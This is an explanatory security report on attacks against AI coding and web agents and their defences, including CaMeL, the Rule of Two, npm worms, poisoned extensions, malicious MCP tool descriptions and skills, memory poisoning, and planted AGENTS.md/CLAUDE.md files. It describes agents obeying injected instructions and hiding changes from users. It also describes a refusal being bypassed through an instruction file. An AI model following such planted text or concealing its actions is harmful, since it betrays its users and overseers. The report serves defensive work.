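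Critics of training point out that developers can only train against attacks they have thought of, while an attacker needs just one they haven't. Ye and colleagues cite earlier work in which human testers reached success rates close to 100% against models with near-perfect benchmark scores. PIPETTE partly addresses this by searching for new attack strategies and teaching a check that doesn't depend on recognising a particular trick. But the check is whether an action serves the user's request, and applying a fix forged to look like a maintainer's appears to serve it. He and colleagues didn't test PIPETTE against forged data, and it may well do little against it.

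### Screening text before the model reads it

An input classifier is a separate, usually smaller model that checks each email or web page before the agent reads it and blocks anything that looks like a prompt injection. It doesn't need access to the agent's weights, so a company can use one with a model it rents.

He and colleagues tested several classifiers on Qwen3-4B, where static injections succeeded 33% of the time without a defence. PIGuard reduced this to 3%, and Meta's Prompt Guard to 10%. Prompt Guard stopped every injection in two of the five attack sets, but in another set 31% still succeeded. A classifier's overall detection rate is therefore a poor predictor of how it will do against an attack phrased in an unfamiliar way.

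The classifiers did almost no harm when nobody was attacking, but under attack they discarded the whole document along with the injection. The agent then completed only 26% of its users' tasks with Prompt Guard, compared with 44% without any defence. An attacker who can't take over the agent could still plant a suspicious sentence in a document to stop the agent from reading it.

Marking outside text more clearly is even easier. Spotlighting, which wraps tool output in extra delimiters, lowered attacks' average success rate only from 33% to 29%. This is roughly what we would expect from role confusion, since the way text sounds affects the model more than its label does.

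A classifier is a reasonable extra layer because most injections on the public web are crude, and a lightweight filter can remove many of them before they reach the model. The strongest argument against classifiers is that an attacker can test an injection on the filter and reword it until it passes, so having one is a poor reason to give an agent more permissions.

### CaMeL, step by step

The remaining defences try to limit what a model can do when an injection fools it. CaMeL, published in 2025 by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind, is one of the most thorough. It builds on a two-model pattern that Willison proposed in 2023, in which a privileged model plans the work and never sees outside text, while a quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. CaMeL adds a record of where every value came from and who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, *CaMeLoT*, 2026).

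Suppose a user types, "Send Dana the file she asks for in her latest email." Dana is a supplier, and someone has broken into her account. The email asks the agent to forward the company's payroll file to an unfamiliar address. An ordinary agent would read this message in the same context window where it decides what to do next, and might comply. CaMeL works as follows:

1. The privileged model reads only the user's sentence. It writes a short program that finds Dana's latest email, extracts the name of the requested file, fetches that file and sends it to Dana's address in the user's contacts.
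2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, starts running the program. It fetches the email and labels the text as coming from Dana.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns a file name, "payroll". It has no way to add a step to the program or send anything itself.
4. The interpreter stores the name with a label showing that it came from the email. It then fetches the file, whose own label shows that only the user and the finance department may read it.
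5. Before sending, the interpreter runs the security policy for the email tool. Dana isn't among the people who may read the payroll file, so the policy refuses.

| Value | Where it came from | Could the attacker change it? |
|---|---|---|
| The program | The user's sentence | No |
| Dana's address | The user's contacts | No |
| The text of the email | Dana's account | Yes |
| The file name | The quarantined model's reading of the email | Yes |
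| The file's contents | The user's drive, selected by the file name | Only by choosing a different file |

Separating the models prevented the email from changing the recipient, because the program never takes an address from the email. The email could still specify which file to send, and only the labels and the policy stopped the agent from sending it. But if the email had named a confidential file that Dana was allowed to read, the agent would have sent it to her account, where the intruder could read it.

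*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, a 2025 survey, reports that the CaMeL defense stopped nearly all the injections in the AgentDojo benchmark with comparable task performance. In tests by He et al. with Qwen3-4B, CaMeL reduced the success rate of static attacks from 33% to under 2%, while the agent's completion of normal tasks fell from 62% to 58%.

Against forged data, the labels matter more than the separation. With the two models but no policies, 25% of Choi and colleagues' attacks still succeeded, because the forged data caused the quarantined model to return a wrong value. Adding CaMeL's normal policies only reduced this to 23%. They traced the small improvement to a bug that dropped the labels from extracted values. In strict mode, no attack succeeded, but the agent's completion of normal tasks fell from 86.5% to 36.5%. Strict mode also restricts actions that depend indirectly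 on untrusted data, and Choi and colleagues had extended the policies to cover the agent's final answer. This drop therefore isn't directly comparable with the four points that He and colleagues measured.

The strongest objection to CaMeL is that it makes agents less useful. Some requests, such as "do whatever Dana's email asks", require the agent to choose its actions based on outside text, which CaMeL forbids. Its supporters can reply that such a request gives control to whoever wrote the email, so the system should refuse it or ask the user to be more specific. That is reasonable for many office tasks, but harder to accept for a coding agent, which often can't know its next step until it has read an error message.

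*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) describes several practical problems with CaMeL. CaMeL trusts the user's prompt, so it won't help if someone persuades the user to paste in a malicious one. Running two models takes longer than running one. Every tool needs a policy, which becomes a burden for a company with hundreds of tools. Information can also leak indirectly. For example, if a secret number determines how many times a program repeats a harmless web request, an outsider can learn the number by counting the requests.

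To restore the lost usefulness, they propose matching the checks to the risk, with light checks for reading, a confirmation for changes within the user's own files, and full checks with extra approval for anything irreversible. This seems sensible, but they work for a security company and report no test of it on CaMeL itself.

Another limitation is that CaMeL checks each tool call only when the program reaches it. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team that requires approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. If the program has no approval step, CaMeL detects this only after doing all the earlier work. Their extension, CaMeLoT, converts the whole program into a map of every possible path before it runs, then checks the paths against rules such as "never disconnect a computer until someone has confirmed which one". If a path breaks a rule, the privileged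 model receives that path as feedback and tries again. The map treats loops conservatively by design, so CaMeLoT also rejects some safe programs.

### Plan-then-execute

A simpler design, plan-then-execute, keeps only CaMeL's first idea. The agent writes its list of actions from the user's request before it reads anything from outside, and then follows the list. If the plan is to read three emails and write a summary, an injected order to delete a folder has no effect because deletion isn't on the list.

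The plan fixes the actions but usually not all the values they use. For example, an agent may plan to pay an invoice and then take the account number from the invoice itself, so a forged invoice can redirect the payment. Choi and colleagues tested IsolateGPT, a system of this type, and found that it reduced the success rate of their forged-data attacks only from 49% to 41%. Their test couldn't measure how much the design helps against injected orders, because GPT-5.2 resisted nearly all of those without it.

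A developer could also set the values in advance, but then the agent couldn't react to anything it learned along the way, including the contents of the invoice. Plan-then-execute therefore suits routine jobs whose steps and inputs the user knows beforehand. A value that has to come from outside needs a separate check, such as comparing the account number with one already on file.

### The Rule of Two

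Meta's "Rule of Two", from October 2025, requires no special architecture. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of three properties: it processes untrusted input, it can reach sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. An agent with all three should have a person supervising it or some other reliable check approving its actions.

The rule resembles Willison's warning, a few months earlier, about the "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out. Any agent with all three can be tricked into leaking the data. Meta's rule is broader because it also covers changes that leak nothing, such as deleting a database.

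The agent in the Dana example has all three properties, since it reads email from outsiders, can open the payroll file and can send messages. To follow the rule, its owner could restrict it to drafting replies for the user to send, or keep it away from confidential files. If ordinary software enforces these limits, an attacker can't persuade the agent to bypass them. The rule doesn't come with an attack success rate, and how well it works depends on whether the owner has correctly identified everything the agent can reach.

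Many of the most useful agents are designed to read untrusted input, hold credentials and run commands. A coding agent that works on public issues does all three, so a rule against combining them without human approval means a person has to keep approving its actions, and people tire of doing so. It can help to split the work between an agent that reads the issues but has no credentials and another that has credentials but never sees the issues. If the first agent passes notes to the second, though, those notes are also untrusted input.

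An agent with only two of the properties can also be dangerous. Willison objected that an agent with no access to private data can still do damage if it reads untrusted text and can change things. Meta presents the rule as an addition to ordinary limits on permissions, which partly answers this objection.

Because the rule applies to one session at a time, memory creates a further loophole. An agent could read a malicious page on Monday, when it has no access to private data, and save a note about it. On Tuesday, in a session with access to private data and email, the harness would load that note as the agent's own. To close this loophole, the owner has to treat such notes as untrusted input, which means recording where each one came from.

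## Checking packages, extensions, tool servers and skills before an agent uses them

CaMeL and the Rule of Two limit what an agent does with text it reads while working. They protect less against something the owner installed on purpose, such as a code package or a set of new tools, because the owner has already decided to trust it. A supply-chain attack exploits that trust by delivering the payload through software the victim chose.

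### What each add-on can run

People extend agents with code packages, editor extensions, MCP servers and skills. These differ in what they can run and when.

| Add-on | What it contains | When it can take effect |
|---|---|---|
| Code package | Code for other programs to use, often with installation scripts | During installation, or when a program loads the package |
| Editor extension | A program that runs inside a code editor with the user's permissions | When the editor loads it, including after an automatic update |
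| MCP server | A program that offers tools, and descriptions of those tools | The code, when the server starts or the agent calls a tool; the descriptions, when the model reads them |
| Skill | Instructions for a task, sometimes with scripts | The instructions, when the model reads them; the scripts, when the agent runs them |

If an MCP server runs on its publisher's computer rather than the user's, the user can't inspect the code, and the publisher can change it without sending an update. Attackers can hide malicious instructions in a tool's description, which is called tool poisoning. The harness loads tool descriptions into the context window, so the model could follow the instructions even if it never calls the tool.

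### How the npm worm spread

The largest attacks of 2026 used code. Most went through npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages, and involved versions of a worm (malware that copies itself to new victims) called Shai-Hulud. It first appeared in September 2025, and Akamai's *Mini Shai-Hulud* describes how it reproduced:

1. A developer installs an infected package, and the worm runs on the developer's machine.
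2. The worm finds a token that allows publishing to npm.
3. It lists every package that the token can publish.
4. It adds its own code to each one and publishes the results as new versions.
5. Other developers install those versions, and the cycle starts again.

The worm doesn't have to break into npm, which accepts the new versions because they arrive with a real maintainer's credentials.

The Mini Shai-Hulud wave began on 11 May 2026 with an attack on TanStack, a popular family of JavaScript libraries. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) summarises the project's own investigation. Without using a stolen token, the attacker copied a TanStack repository and submitted a pull request that looked harmless. TanStack's automated checks ran the submitted code with permission to write to a cache of reusable files that the release process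 also read. The code left malicious files there.

About eight hours later, a maintainer merged an unrelated change, and the release process loaded the malicious files. The malware then used that process's permissions to publish 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes. Outside researchers noticed within about 20 minutes. TanStack said detection could have taken far longer if the malware hadn't accidentally broken some tests.

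The attack soon spread to packages linked to Mistral AI, UiPath and others. Akamai found that the malware searched more than 1,000 locations for credentials, including those for cloud accounts, GitHub and cryptocurrency wallets. The malware also added hooks to Claude Code's settings, and these hooks remained after the victim uninstalled the package. On 12 May the worm's source code appeared on GitHub, so anyone could adapt it.

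A second wave followed on 19 May, this time from a stolen npm account. Carlsen-Phelan's *Mini Shai-Hulud targets AI coding agents* reports about 323 infected packages. ITPro's *Is Shai-Hulud back?* reports 639 malicious versions for the same wave, a higher figure because one package can have several. In June, attackers hid backdoors for Claude Code's configuration files in 32 packages in npm's @redhat-cloud-services namespace, according to AI Productivity's *Active Malware Campaign Targets Claude Code Users via Compromised npm Packages*. Developers normally downloaded those packages about 117,000 times a week.

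The August campaign, ChainDrop, was larger. The attackers took over the GitHub account of the person who maintains Keyv and Cacheable, two widely used libraries for storing temporary data, and added malicious code directly to the projects' main branches. Aikido, the security company that named the campaign, counted at least 868 affected packages in 1,381 versions. The headline of TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* mistakenly gives the number of versions as the number of packages. OX Security counted just over 440 packages in its *Shai-Hulud Outbreak Debrief* (2026).

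Both articles mention two billion monthly downloads, but this figure measures how popular the packages normally are. Only people who installed a malicious version were at risk. It is unclear how many did, but OX found more than 3,800 public GitHub repositories containing credentials stolen by ChainDrop and other recent versions of the worm, which shows that the thefts were extensive.

OX also found the worm through an entry in the official MCP Registry, a public list of tool servers. The entry linked to an infected GitHub repository, and opening that repository in Claude Code or VS Code could run the malware. The entry also linked to a Python package, which was clean, so scanning only the package would have missed the worm.

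The latest campaign hit Tensorlake, a service that lets developers run AI agents in isolated environments. On 8 October, an attacker published a malicious version of the package developers install to use it. Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026) reports that researchers detected the malicious version about 11 minutes later. The package usually had about 12,000 downloads a week. Socket's *TensorLake npm SDK Compromised in ChainDrop Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Attack* (2026) links the malware to ChainDrop.

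The malware ran during installation, on the developer's own machine, so Tensorlake's sandbox didn't help. It looked for publishing tokens, wallets and the configuration files of AI development tools. Under some conditions, it could wipe the user's home directory if someone revoked a stolen GitHub token. It could look up the address of its command server on the Ethereum blockchain, which let the attackers move the server without publishing a new version.

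npm had introduced malware scanning by then. It holds each new release for five to 15 minutes while an automated system checks it. In September, four packages passed this check with exactly the same malicious file as the 19 May wave, ITPro reports. Comparing the file with a list of known malware would have been enough to catch it. A package's presence on npm is therefore weak evidence that it's safe.

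### Why valid provenance records didn't stop it

A provenance attestation is a signed record of the repository and build process that produced a package. It's meant to expose packages built elsewhere and uploaded with a stolen token. The malicious TanStack packages had valid attestations, and CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack* calls this the first documented case of its kind.

The signatures were genuine. TanStack's real release process had built the packages, as the records stated, but it had loaded the attacker's files first. An attestation shows where a package was built, so it can be accurate even if something that went into the build was unsafe. The same problem arises if attackers add code to a project's main branch, as in ChainDrop, because an accurate record would still point to the genuine repository.

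Attestations are still worth checking because they make a stolen token less useful if the installer rejects packages without a valid attestation. An attacker then has to get into the repository or the release process, which is usually harder.

A related measure is trusted publishing, in which the release process requests a short-lived token each time it publishes, so developers don't need to keep a permanent token on their laptops, where a worm could find it. But TanStack already used trusted publishing, and the malware obtained a token from inside the release process.

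### The poisoned Claude Code extension

On 29 October 2026, someone placed a malicious version of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in the marketplace of Cursor, the coding agent and editor. The extension was available for about 11 hours, from 2:27 am to 1:35 pm Pacific time. Cursor's *Security notice* says that at most 5,000 users were affected. An updated Japanese version, *セキュリティに関するお知らせ*, lists two malicious releases, 2.1.312 and 2.1.313, for Windows and macOS.

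The attacker had inserted a short program before the extension's normal code. OpenSourceMalware's *Trojanized Claude Code Extension Plants an SSH Backdoor* (2026) describes it as 66 lines long and found nothing else changed, so Claude Code itself would have behaved normally. The program ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension. It then tried to do the following:

- Add the attacker's key to the list of keys allowed to log in through SSH, a standard system for remote access.
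- Open a connection to the attacker's server that the attacker could use to reach the computer, and retry it about every 60 seconds.
- Install a startup item so that the connection would return after a restart.
- Send the attacker details about the computer and its user.

According to Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor*, those details included the names of up to 40 environment variables that looked like credentials, but not their values. From the names alone, the attacker could tell which computers were worth revisiting.

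The malware couldn't turn on the computer's SSH service without administrator rights, which it usually lacked. Cursor says the attacker couldn't have logged in to machines where this step failed. But Phorion, the security company that found the extension, points out that the attacker's key was ready to use on any Mac where the user had already enabled remote login. Anyone who logged in could then have edited the agent's settings and memory or stolen its credentials.

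Researchers disagree about whether the malicious extension also appeared on Open VSX, a public registry that supplies extensions to Cursor and similar editors. Phorion and OpenSourceMalware said their copies came from there, but Ax Sharma, of the security company Manifold, disputes that the Open VSX version was malicious. The evidence for Cursor's marketplace is stronger because Cursor confirmed it.

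How the attacker replaced the extension is also unclear. Microsoft said Anthropic had confirmed its systems weren't breached, according to Mynavi News' *Claude Codeを装う悪意ある拡張機能がCursorで配布、SSHバックドア設置を試みる* (2026). Cursor changed its access keys and rebuilt the marketplace, but its notice doesn't explain how the break-in happened.

### Payloads made of text

Other attacks put some or all of the payload into text that the model reads. SANDWORM_MODE, which researchers at Socket found in February 2026, used both code and text. It spread through 19 npm packages with names resembling those of popular tools, including Claude Code. Help Net Security's *Self-spreading npm malware targets developers in new supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the malware stole cryptocurrency keys within seconds of installation, then usually waited 48 to 96 hours before starting its second stage. A developer who tested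 one of the packages for an afternoon would usually have missed the second stage.

In the second stage, the malware installed its own MCP server and added it to the settings of any coding assistant it found, including Claude Code and Cursor. According to SC Media's *SANDWORM_MODE*, the server offered three tools with ordinary names, including one presented as a code checker. The tool descriptions contained instructions for the assistant to collect private keys and other credentials and pass them to the tool, where the malware could pick them up.

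This approach could help the attacker avoid detection, because security software may flag a program that searches a disk for private keys, whereas coding assistants routinely read files. But it worked only if the assistant obeyed the descriptions, and how often any did is unknown. Socket's researchers thought the malware was still under development.

A skill can be malicious without containing a malicious program. Researchers at Zenity Labs found attackers copying existing skills on skills.sh, a public registry run by the web company Vercel. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, the copies were harmless at first, but once enough people had installed them, the attackers added instructions telling agents to collect credentials and send them out. One family of these skills had more than 1.7 million installs, but this isn't a count of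 victims, since one person can install a skill many times. Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills they knew about, but anyone who had already installed one still had to delete it.

The security company ESET examined 900,000 public skills. *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* (Palmer, 2026) reports that during the first half of 2026, the number of skills ESET blocked as malicious rose from about 600 to over 3,000, and the number it considered suspicious rose from about 10,000 to over 25,000. If all the blocked skills were among the 900,000, ESET considered roughly one skill in 300 malicious by the end of the period. Some of the increase may come from better detection or from growth in the total number of skills.

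OX ran a broader survey of 542,207 packages, MCP servers and skills between July and October 2026. Infosecurity Magazine reports the share of flagged components that contained each type of attack:

| Flagged component | Prompt injection or tool poisoning | Code that runs on installation or import |
|---|---|---|
| MCP servers | 22% | 16% |
| Skills | 26% | 0% |

These percentages are shares of the components OX flagged as suspicious, not of the 542,207 it examined. The article doesn't give the number flagged, so we can't use them to estimate how likely a randomly chosen MCP server is to be malicious. The 0% for skills is unsurprising, because a skill is mostly text and usually has nothing to run on installation.

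OX says 44% of the skills contained instructions to send data out, but a harmless skill that posts reports would contain such instructions too. It also says 82% of MCP servers were malicious in the first version it saw. It presumably means 82% of flagged servers, since otherwise most of the servers in the survey would be malicious.

OX sells security products for AI agents, so it benefits if customers worry about these attacks. Even so, the comparison between text and code suggests that scanning only for malicious code will miss many bad MCP servers and skills.

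### A checking procedure

Each of the following checks would have stopped only some of these attacks. Ordinary software should enforce them where possible, because agents increasingly install packages and extensions themselves. Carlsen-Phelan's employer, Sonar, sells a tool that tells a coding agent to look up each new package in a database of known malware. Carlsen-Phelan acknowledges that the agent may ignore this instruction and that new malware takes time to reach the database.

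**Checking the publisher** means finding out which account published the component and whether the organisation it claims to come from owns that account. For an MCP server, this includes checking the linked repository as well as the package. This check would have stopped 77 counterfeit extensions that Manifold found on Open VSX between 26 July and 1 August. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fake Open VSX Extensions Harvest Private Repo and CI Data* explains that each used the name of a real extension but came from an account that didn't own it. Manifold recommends that automated installers reject any extension marked as having an unverified publisher.

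Checking the publisher wouldn't have stopped the poisoned Claude Code extension, which appeared under the real extension's name in Cursor's own marketplace. As Sharma said, this check doesn't help when the publisher is real.

**Pinning** a component means installing one exact version until someone approves a change. A package's pin should also cover all its dependencies, which developers usually record in a lockfile. A project pinned to an earlier version of Tensorlake's package wouldn't have installed the malicious release on 8 October. Turning off automatic updates would have given existing users of the Claude Code extension similar protection.

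Pinning wouldn't have helped someone who chose one of the SANDWORM_MODE packages by mistake, because the pinned version would have been malicious. Pinning also can't stop the code of an MCP server from changing if the server runs on its publisher's computers.

Many package managers can **delay new releases** by refusing versions that are less than a certain number of days old. Waiting one day would have avoided the malicious Tensorlake and TanStack releases, which researchers found within minutes. It wouldn't have stopped two of the ChainDrop packages, which OX says stayed on npm for three days, but waiting a week would have.

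Even if everyone waited before installing new packages, security companies could still discover some malware, because they scan new packages without waiting for victims. But the broken tests that helped expose the TanStack attack were a matter of luck, and a quieter worm might go unnoticed until the delay ends. Waiting also postpones security fixes, so there has to be a way to approve an urgent one early.

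Teams can set their package manager to install packages without running their install scripts. This setting would have prevented the Tensorlake malware from starting during installation. Some legitimate packages need their scripts to work, so a team usually has to keep a short list of exceptions.

Blocking the usual pre-installation scripts wouldn't have reliably stopped the 19 May wave. According to Carlsen-Phelan, the infected packages also fetched code from a GitHub repository, and that code ran even when those scripts were blocked. SANDWORM_MODE also got around this defence, since its code ran when a program loaded the package.

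**Reviewers should read tool descriptions and skills as they would read code.** They should ask what each instruction would make the agent do, and why a tool for checking code would need a private key. The review has to cover every server in the agent's settings, because malware can add its own, as SANDWORM_MODE did with an MCP server. Someone who read that server's descriptions this way could have removed it before an assistant followed them, but the malware's first stage would already have stolen other credentials.

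A language model used to read a component should have no tools or credentials, like the quarantined model in CaMeL. Reading the marketplace listing does not replace reading the component itself. The listings for nineteen of the counterfeit Open VSX extensions described most of their data collection accurately, but one listing falsely stated that the extension did not send the most sensitive item.

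Reading a skill once, before installation, wouldn't have stopped the attack on skills.sh, because the copied skills were still harmless then.

The harness or a separate program can **watch for later changes** by storing a copy of each skill and tool description. If the text changes, it can block the component until someone has reviewed the change. This would have caught the instructions that attackers later added to the copied skills. It wouldn't have caught the counterfeit Open VSX extensions, whose only purpose was to send data, so there was no harmless version to compare them with.

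When an MCP server runs on its publisher's computers, this check covers the descriptions but not the code behind them. OX found that 67% of MCP servers ran this way. The owner can still limit what data the agent sends to such a server and which of its own credentials it can use there.

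## Protecting an agent's memory, instruction files and settings

Uninstalling a malicious package doesn't always get rid of the attacker. The Mini Shai-Hulud worm left hooks in Claude Code's settings that kept running after the package was gone. Memory and instruction files can also preserve an attacker's control, because the harness reloads them in later sessions. The attacker may not need a package, since an agent that can write to these files may change them after reading a malicious email or web page.

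| Component | What the harness does with it | What an attacker gains by changing it |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Adds saved notes to the context window, either all of them or the ones that seem relevant | Text that the model takes for its own notes |
| Instruction files | Adds them to the context window, usually at the start of a session | Text that the model takes for standing orders |
| Settings | Applies them directly | Commands that run automatically, fewer approval prompts or a different model server |

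The model can refuse to follow a malicious note or order. It can't refuse a malicious setting, because the harness applies settings itself.

### How a payload gets into memory and stays there

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Zombie Agents*, describe how an agent's memory changes with a short formula:

*M*ⱼ₊₁ = *F*(*M*ⱼ, *C*ⱼ)

*M*ⱼ is the agent's memory at the start of session *j*, *C*ⱼ is the text of that session, including any web pages the agent read, and *F* is the process that selects what to save. An attacker who publishes a page the agent reads controls part of *C*ⱼ. If *F* saves that part, the attacker's text becomes part of *M*ⱼ₊₁ and can influence later sessions.

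The simplest version of *F* keeps a fixed length of recent text and cuts off the oldest, so an injected instruction should eventually disappear. Yang and colleagues prevented this with a payload that made the agent reread the attacker's page before every action, adding a fresh copy to the newest part of the memory each time. The attack therefore depends on the page, and taking it down would presumably let the last copy expire.

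Other agents save notes in a database and retrieve only those closest in meaning to the user's request. A payload saved during a shopping task wouldn't normally be retrieved when the user books a flight. The researchers therefore put copies of the payload in sentences on many common subjects, so that at least one copy would resemble almost any request.

Tests of both methods used simple web agents running Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash. The agents first did tasks that led them to the attacker's page, then 20 unrelated tasks. In the agents that kept recent text, the payload remained throughout, while ordinary injections disappeared once enough new text had arrived. In the agents with a database, about 240 copies of the payload built up, and roughly 23 of every 50 notes retrieved were malicious. But this buildup took 300 rounds of tasks designed to lead to the attacker's page, far more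 exposure than most users would have.

Summarising a session instead of saving it word for word, as many agents do, made attacks succeed much less often. Agents with the raw history in memory carried out the attacker's command in about 77% of later tasks, compared with between 3% and 15% when they saved reflections or lessons learned. A payload survives summarising when the model writing the summary treats it as a lesson worth keeping, and Yang and colleagues don't consider summarising a valid defence.

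Changing the agent's prompt helped much less. The researchers tried repeating the user's task, adding a warning, and putting delimiters around outside text, but the attack's success rate stayed above 60% each time. The delimiters surrounded the current web page but not the notes retrieved from memory, so they did not enclose a payload already stored there.

*When Malicious Instructions Persist* (Huang, Zhang and Jia, 2026) tested two harnesses that people use, OpenClaw and Claude Code, with DeepSeek and Qwen models instead of Anthropic's. The results are therefore a poor guide to how Claude would behave.

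The researchers made four versions of each of 30 quiz questions, with a different payload in the middle of each version. Each payload was a polite request to remember a rule, such as inviting a certain address to every new calendar event. They saved every version as text, a PDF and an image, which made 360 samples. The agent's task was only to answer the question. In a new session, the researchers asked for something harmless, such as a calendar event, and checked whether the agent also followed the rule.

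Claude Code saved the rule in 66.9% of trials and OpenClaw in 73.7%. In the later sessions, Claude Code acted on it 81.7% of the time and OpenClaw 55.5%. These later trials apparently all began with the rule already in memory, so the whole attack would succeed roughly 55% of the time against Claude Code and 41% against OpenClaw.

Claude Code saved the rule 83% of the time when the request sounded like the user ("please help me") and 48% when it was impersonal. This is consistent with the role confusion that Ye and colleagues found, but the same change in wording made almost no difference on OpenClaw.

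Huang and colleagues also tested whether ordinary use would weaken the attack. After five harmless tasks, Claude Code still followed the calendar rule in 93% of trials, down from 97%. The attack's success rate for a rule about filling in forms fell from 87% to 50%. Ordinary use can therefore weaken the effect of a poisoned memory, but owners can't rely on it to do so.

An attacker can sometimes write to an agent's memory without manipulating the model. Black Hat MEA's *GenAI and the emergence of persistent memory threats* describes a flaw that the security company LayerX found in ChatGPT Atlas. An attacker who tricked a logged-in user could make the browser send a forged request that added hidden instructions to ChatGPT's memory. Training the model to resist injections wouldn't have prevented this.

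Criminals don't seem to have taken up memory poisoning much. According to IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the IT company Conscia, said in late 2026 that most demonstrations still came from security researchers. He expects attackers to adopt it as a quiet form of persistence. He notes that such an attack may leave no malware or stolen password for ordinary security tools to find, so some cases could have gone unnoticed.

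### Remote control through memory

A poisoned memory can also contain an instruction to fetch more instructions. In Embrace The Red's *AI Domination*, Rehberger describes the 2024 ChatGPT demonstration, which began when a user asked ChatGPT to look at a GitHub issue. Text in the issue caused ChatGPT to save a memory, and from then on ChatGPT fetched new instructions whenever the user started a conversation.

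ChatGPT kept copies of pages it had visited, so rereading the same page would have returned the old order. Rehberger therefore put each new order in a separate, numbered GitHub issue and had ChatGPT keep count in its memory. Using GitHub also got him past a filter meant to stop ChatGPT from visiting arbitrary sites. He used this channel to change the user's name in memory and make ChatGPT generate an image. He also found a way to get data out through a cloud storage account whose access logs he could read.

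Rehberger reported all this to OpenAI in early October 2024 and recommended that ChatGPT ask the user before saving a memory. By March 2026, when he built Agent Commander, agents had many more places where an attacker could store instructions. In OpenClaw, he used the agent's file of routine chores. NanoClaw, a smaller agent, had no such file, so he had it create a scheduled task. He could take control of OpenClaw by sending an email, without any action by the user.

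In Embrace The Red, Rehberger gives two more reasons why routine chores suit an attacker. The agent can finish a chore without messaging the user, so the user may see nothing. Owners also often run chores on a cheaper model, which is usually easier to fool. Rehberger suggests that owners keep the better model and save money by running the chores less often. Anyone protecting an agent's memory should also protect its chore files and scheduled tasks.

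### Instruction files

The model gives an instruction file more weight than most other text, because the harness presents it as standing orders. Researchers at the security company Check Point described a user who asked Claude Code to help break into Mexican government systems and was refused. The user then put guidelines for penetration testing (authorised break-ins that test security) into its instruction file, CLAUDE.md, and Claude Code accepted them in every later session. ETN's *Tekoälyagentti voidaan kaapata projektitiedostolla* reports that AI carried out 5,317 commands over 34 sessions in response to 1,088 typed ones. The attacker was the agent's own user, so this wasn't a takeover, but an outsider who can write to the file gets the same lasting effect.

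On 22 October 2026, Forever Security reported finding a malicious AGENTS.md in a customer's Downloads folder. The file had led the customer's coding agent to try to install function-color, a malicious npm package, but Forever's software stopped it. Nobody knew how the file had got there. Forever's researchers, Gal Weizman and Omer Samet, showed that a web page can save such a file without the user clicking anything. According to Mynavi News' *CodexとClaude Codeに攻撃の恐れ、悪意ある指示ファイルで不正コード実行* (2026), operating systems ask for approval before running a downloaded program, but they don't ask for plain text files.

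The researchers then opened Codex in a folder containing the file and gave it an ordinary task. In more than 90% of attempts, Codex added a tool server to its own settings and installed the package before starting the task, according to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder*. Most of the tests used a harmless program that opened a calculator. The changed settings applied to the whole computer, so later Codex sessions loaded the attacker's server whichever project the user opened.

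The file was 13 kilobytes long and read like dull engineering guidelines. Its length seems to have mattered, because Codex refused a short request to install the package.

Claude Code was harder to fool, but a different attack worked. Weizman and Samet wrote their own CLAUDE.md with an instruction to change the address where the agent sends its requests to the model. The file described the new address as a company's internal gateway, which is plausible because companies route requests this way. Claude Code made the change in about half of the tests.

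Every request to the model carries the user's login token, so the researchers' server received it. When they sent a captured token to Anthropic's service, the service accepted them as the victim. The server could also pose as the model the next time Claude Code started in that folder. It could return tool calls containing commands, and the harness would run them with the sandbox off. In about a fifth of tests, the researchers got code to run within the first session by having Claude Code start a helper agent, which used the new address immediately.

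The attack works only if the browser saves downloads without asking and the user starts an agent in the Downloads folder. Codex ignores an AGENTS.md in a folder it doesn't trust, so the user must already have worked with Codex in Downloads. OpenAI's *Codex* documentation also describes a default sandbox that has no network access and typically confines the agent to its current folder. The attack edits a settings file elsewhere and downloads a package, so it presumably needs looser settings or a user who approves those steps.

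About half of Forever's customers run an agent in the Downloads folder at least sometimes. Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* reports that Claude Code had started there more than 1,300 times on their computers. These customers probably use agents more than most people, since Forever's business is monitoring AI agents. Forever also sells the product that stopped the original attack, and all the success rates come from Forever itself. The discovery is one confirmed case of a malicious file aimed at Codex. The researchers devised the attack on Claude Code themselves, so it isn't evidence that criminals are stealing tokens this way.

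Settings files that send Claude Code's requests to third-party servers do exist outside the laboratory, though. *Beyond source code* (Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra, 2026) describes two that people had submitted to VirusTotal, Google's service for checking suspicious files. At least one also switched off error reports and cost warnings. The company behind one of the servers accepted only cryptocurrency and had no legal entity that the researchers could verify. Users may have chosen this server knowingly, perhaps for cheap access to Claude, but its operator could still read their prompts and source code.

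Attackers can also change instruction files without using a browser. Daniel Vaughan's *IssueTrojanBench* (2026) describes a benchmark in which malicious issues contained requests for coding agents to add permissive rules to AGENTS.md, and 84.7% of these attacks succeeded.

In another test, NVIDIA's security staff built a malicious code library that checked whether it was running inside Codex and, if so, wrote an AGENTS.md file with instructions to add a five-minute delay to the user's program and not mention the delay when summarizing the changes. According to NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, OpenAI replied that the attack added little to the risk of a compromised library. OpenAI has a point, because the library could already run code, but the attack moved the harm into code written by the agent, where a reviewer who relied on the agent's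 summary would miss it.

### Hooks and approval prompts

Tenable's *Your AI agent’s config is now the payload* (2026) describes how one version of the Shai-Hulud worm installed its hooks. The worm saved a program in the user's home directory, outside the infected package's folder. It then searched for the settings of AI coding tools and added a hook that ran the program at the start of every session. It left the developer's existing hooks in place, so they kept working and nothing seemed wrong. Uninstalling the package removed neither the program nor the worm's hook.

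For tools that use instruction files, the worm wrote the order as text and told the model not to mention it to the user, so this version works only if the model follows the order.

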